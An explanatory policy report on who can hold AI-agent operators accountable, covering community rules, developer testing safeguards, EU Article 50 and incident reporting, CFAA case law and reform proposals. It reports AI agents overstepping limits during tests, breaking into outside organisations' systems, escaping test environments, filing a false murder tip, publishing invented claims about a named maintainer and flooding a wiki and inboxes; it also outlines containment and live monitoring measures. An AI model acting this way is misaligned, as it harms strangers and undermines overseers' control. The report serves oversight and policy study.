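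Communities can also correct mistakes quickly. The Linux kernel community introduced a label, found that it didn't work and withdrew it within a year, much faster than most legislatures could have. Volunteers also know the burdens firsthand.

Communities are sometimes unfair to outsiders. Kroah-Hartman accused Minnesota researchers of bad faith over honest patches, and Wikipedia's editors asked Jacobs for more personal details than they needed. But refusing a contribution does the contributor little harm, because they can usually publish the code or article elsewhere. Someone whose name or employer ends up in a public dispute has more to lose, so communities should be much slower to identify people than to block their agents.

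A community can refuse code and close accounts, but it can't make an anonymous operator reveal who they are, switch off an agent, preserve its logs or pay for the clean-up. Scott Shambaugh heard from MJ Rathbun's operator only because the operator chose to write. The threat of losing good standing on Wikipedia also has no effect on someone who never had it.

When a community can't reach an agent's operator, its remaining defences mostly burden its own members. Leitner's password keeps out human visitors as well as agents, and a project that closes its pull requests loses beginners who have done nothing wrong. Communities are well placed to decide what agents may do on their sites, but if they have to enforce those decisions alone, they may have to become less open to everyone.

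## What developers, universities, regulators and courts can enforce

Other institutions have some powers that communities lack. AI developers can act within hours, but mostly only when they choose to. Regulators and courts can compel unwilling people to cooperate, though usually months or years after the damage.

### How developers changed their tests

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it then asked of every organisation that tests those models with reduced safeguards:

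- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish one that doesn't.
- Tell the model what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a description that may turn out to be false.
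- Monitor each run live, and end it if the agent leaves its scope.

The developer can enforce these rules because it controls the model. An evaluator that refuses them may not get to test the model, even a government body that no ethics board supervises. Evaluators can also act quickly themselves. On the day the UK AI Security Institute discovered its agents' attacks, it ended the tests, disabled all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

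Anthropic designed its August changes mainly to prevent break-ins. A new classifier blocks a model that tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets online. It might not have blocked the false murder tip, because that agent was supposed to visit real web pages. In September, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. A search for break-ins can easily miss a form submitted on a public website, and the police heard about the tip a month after that report.

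Anthropic has notified everyone affected by the four break-ins. One happened in January, but staff didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. The people it affected waited about seven months or more to be told.

A developer can also close the account of someone whose agent harasses people. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to close.

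### Outside investigators need an invitation

OpenAI brought in three nonprofit researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and allowed only a few days at its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

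Anthropic gave METR better terms for investigating its own incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have the same access to internal systems as employees. But METR can extend the investigation only if Anthropic agrees. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access. He wanted dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they needed. That would probably require a law, because few companies would volunteer.

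An invited investigator is still much better than none. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures and withdrew that milder reading about six weeks later. It deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders could hardly have made it themselves, because Anthropic had the transcripts. METR has the same problem with its own tests. METR (2026) reported that a first scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, but readers cannot yet check this.

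### Universities, funders and publishers

Universities can act quickly. The University of Minnesota suspended the kernel research on the day its computer science department learned the details. A university can also discipline its staff, a funder can stop a grant and a conference can reject a paper. But these powers are limited even over academics. The University of Zurich, for example, could not legally stop its researchers from publishing.

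They also matter only to people who need a salary, a grant or a publication. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment too, but apparently had none of these to lose. AI companies publish their test results on their own websites, so no editor can reject them.

When academics study agents, conferences may be better placed than ethics boards to protect the people those agents affect. A board may decide that a study of a model has no human subjects, as the University of Minnesota's board did with a study of patches. USENIX Security requires authors to discuss ethics whatever a board decides. Its reviewers could ask which real sites an agent visited, how many people it contacted and who cleaned up afterwards. A funder could ask the same questions before paying, while the researchers can still change the plan.

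### Europe's duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but not this duty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents, including when they contact people other than their user. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it should build the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The Commission's example is an email with an AI label at the top. A notice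 in the terms and conditions is not enough. The Commission also suggests that agents could use the EU's digital identity wallets to prove their identity and permissions.

Scott Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI, so learning whom it was acting for would have helped him most. The requirement to disclose this has the weakest legal basis. In comments on a draft of the guidelines, Conventus Law pointed out that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission had considered adding agents in recent amendments but decided against it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

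All the main cases began before the duty took effect. If it had applied to them, the results would have been mixed:

| Case | Would Article 50 have required disclosure? | What would it have added? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village's emails | Probably, for recipients in the EU | Little, since the email to Rob Pike named the model and the project |
| MJ Rathbun | Probably, but the duty would fall on whoever supplied the agent software | The operator's identity, unless the operator removed the disclosure |
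| The Zurich comments | Probably not, because of an exemption for scientific research | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki | Doubtful, since they were only supposed to read the web | Perhaps a label |

The research exemption covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers who want to know whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human don't have to disclose the AI. The Zurich team's experiment on r/changemyview was close to this example. Ethical standards and data protection law still apply to such studies, but the team didn't follow the ethical advice it received.

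Under the Act, anyone who has grounds to think that a provider has broken the rule, including an uninvolved person, can complain to a regulator. The regulator can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcing. The EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

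Article 50 protects strangers from being misled about what they are talking to, but it doesn't limit how much of their time an agent can take up. An operator could have an agent send 300 properly labelled emails or open 50 properly labelled pull requests without breaking the rule.

### Incident reports and the EU's investigations

The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Nolan gives a deadline of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. If OpenAI staff found the activity on DseWiki on 21 June, and it counted as a serious incident, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 6 July.

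Thousands of junk pages on a quiet wiki may not have counted as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The junk pages don't obviously fit any of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

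OpenAI reported the wiki incident, though it may not have been required to. It filed no formal report on another incident involving RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But even a prompt report would have gone to officials, not to DseWiki's moderator.

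The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was taking the wiki incident "very seriously" (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). In October, the office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story.

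The Commission's requests came about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which is fairly quick for a regulator but too slow to help someone whose site is filling with junk. They reportedly concern the breaches of Hugging Face and three other organisations, and the Commission wanted to know whether these had affected anyone in the EU. DseWiki's owner lives in Austria, but the requests don't seem to cover his wiki.

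The Act's general exemption for research could also prevent enforcement, because the breaches happened during tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the breaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Commission's argument seems sensible, since developers need freedom to experiment in a laboratory, but an agent attacking a stranger's systems is operating outside it. Similarly, the Article 50 guidelines' exemption for testing before release already excludes tests in real-world conditions.

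### US states and the White House

American disclosure laws mostly protect customers and voters. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah and Maine have rules for businesses that use chatbots with consumers. These laws probably wouldn't cover the agent that thanked Rob Pike or MJ Rathbun's dealings with matplotlib's maintainers, since neither case involved a customer or a vote.

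Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it mostly defines those incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk.

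The White House and AI companies have a voluntary accord that sets a December 2026 deadline for bringing in outside auditors. Those auditors might notice that a company's agents are bothering strangers, if they are asked to check. But a maintainer can't invoke the accord, because it is between the companies and the White House, and it doesn't bind hobbyists or small organisations such as Sage.

### Who "accesses" a website?

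To win its hacking claim against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Amazon had to show that the company intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered only the access requirement. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses the computer, which means a person. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and gets instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. As Ropes & Gray notes, Amazon had refused Perplexity's AI products permission before Perplexity released its browser, but this didn't change the court's conclusion.

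Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, thinks the hard part is identifying who is responsible. This is easy when a shopper sends an agent to buy toilet paper. But the court distinguished the case from the earlier *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had sent messages through Facebook. It left open whether a developer is the one accessing a site if its servers contact the site directly or it has more control over the agent. When OpenAI tests its own agents on its own machines, there is no shopper between the company and the site.

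Even then, the law requires intent. Masnick reports a general view that charges over the summer's break-ins are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. A court convicted Robert Morris under the same law after he released a self-spreading program in 1988 that spread beyond his control. But he had written the program to enter other people's computers. If an agent isn't a person and its operator never intended the break-in, perhaps nobody has committed the crime.

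The ruling settles little beyond hacking law. It concerned only a preliminary order, and the lawsuit continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for agents. Hacking law is also hard to apply to most of the unwanted contacts described so far, because Pike's inbox, matplotlib's pull requests and DseWiki's edit page were open to strangers.

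### Why it is hard to sue over lost time

The $5,000 threshold alone would rule out claims by most volunteers. If deleting the agents' pages from DseWiki took 38 hours, each hour would have to be worth about $132 to meet the threshold. The five hours spent reading AI Village's 300 emails would have to be worth $1,000 each. The 145-hour kernel recheck would reach $5,000 at about $34 an hour, but only if the work of 85 people were added together. A court might not count unpaid time as a loss at all.

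Other claims have similar problems. US courts usually don't award damages for carelessness when someone loses time or money but suffers no injury or property damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had distracted people but hadn't damaged Intel's computers or interfered with how they ran. A website can sometimes sue for breach of its terms of use, but a person with a public email address usually has no such terms.

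Shambaugh might have had a better case, because the agent published invented details about him by name. He could also have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order the web hosts to hand over account records. Ordering that disclosure is the most useful thing courts can do that communities can't. But a lawsuit takes months and requires a lawyer, so most people who have lost an afternoon to an agent will reasonably decide not to sue.

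### Five proposals

The easiest reform to imagine is an ethics board for agents that operate in public. A reviewer with no stake in the project would ask beforehand whom the agent might bother and what happens if it goes wrong. A reviewer could have told Sage to keep its agents' emails as unsent drafts. But university boards already have heavy workloads, and a board for public agents would have a far heavier one if every hobbyist had to apply. Review could be required only of organisations that test agents on the live web or run large numbers of them. Those organisations could set up their own boards quickly, but these would have the same weakness as Facebook's internal panel unless they included outsiders and published their decisions.

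Mandatory incident reporting has the most support among the critics Nolan quotes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted it for general-purpose AI, and that existing proposals conflict on both design and purpose. A regulator trying to spot dangerous models needs detailed technical reports on serious cases, while a moderator needs short messages about minor ones. A combined system would either send the regulator too many minor reports or leave the moderator uninformed.

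A separate duty to notify the people affected would avoid this. When an agent has sent, posted or changed something it wasn't supposed to, its operator would have a week from discovery to tell whoever runs the site what happened, which accounts were involved and whom to contact. European data protection law similarly requires organisations to tell people directly about a data breach that puts them at high risk. The main objection is that companies might search less hard for incidents they would then have to admit. Regulators could reduce that temptation by punishing late notice more heavily than the incident itself.

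Making operators liable would put the cost on those who can most easily prevent the harm. It would also fit the Ninth Circuit's view of an agent as a tool. But the operator may be anonymous or have no money, and individual losses are tiny. US telephone-marketing law deals with small losses by letting people claim $500 for certain unlawful calls without proving what they lost. At that rate, AI Village's 300 emails would have cost Sage $150,000, far too much for a few hours of nuisance. At $10 an email, Sage would have owed $3,000, enough to make it worth having someone read the drafts. Developers also need to be liable when their agents ignore clear instructions, or operators will pay for faults they couldn't have prevented.

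Registration would connect an agent to someone who can answer for it. The register wouldn't have to be public. An operator could use a pseudonym on GitHub while a registrar kept the real name and released it only on a court's order. That would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to without exposing the operator to public harassment. But operators with bad intentions wouldn't register, and a database of everyone who runs an agent would itself be a privacy risk. Registration would do little unless sites gave registered agents better access.

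A duty to notify looks like the best place to start. It would place almost no burden on a careful operator, it doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do, and it would have helped DseWiki's moderator more than any other proposal.

### Matching lessons to institutions

No single institution is well placed to enforce all the lessons from the earlier experiments:

| Lesson | Best placed to enforce it | Main gap |
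|---|---|---|
| Ask whoever runs the place | Communities, through posted rules | They can't reach an operator who ignores them |
| Don't deceive people for a study | Universities, funders and conferences | Companies and hobbyists don't need their approval |
| Limit how much of strangers' time an agent uses | Developers of agent products, through sending limits and approval steps | Nothing obliges them to build these in |
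| Disclose the AI and whom it acts for | EU regulators | Naming the operator rests on non-binding guidance |
| Stop at a refusal | Developers, with courts for persistent cases | Most losses are too small for a lawsuit |
| Test in isolation first | Developers, as a condition of access to their models | They judge their own compliance |
| Tell people quickly | Regulators, if lawmakers give them a duty to enforce | Current rules mostly send reports to officials |

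Developers appear three times in the table because they can build a limit into the product before anyone gets hurt. Holding every first message to a stranger by default until the user approves it would help maintainers more than most lawsuits would. It would also make the product slightly more annoying to use, and a company that adds it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good reason for regulators to require it of all developers.

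None of these institutions has much power over an anonymous hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home. Web hosts and code platforms can close that person's accounts, and a court can sometimes identify the person, but usually only after the agent has done its damage.

No one reliably makes operators pay for the clean-up either. The AI Office may eventually fine OpenAI, but the fine wouldn't go to DseWiki's moderator. At $50 an hour, 38 hours of deleting pages would come to $1,900, which OpenAI could offer to pay.
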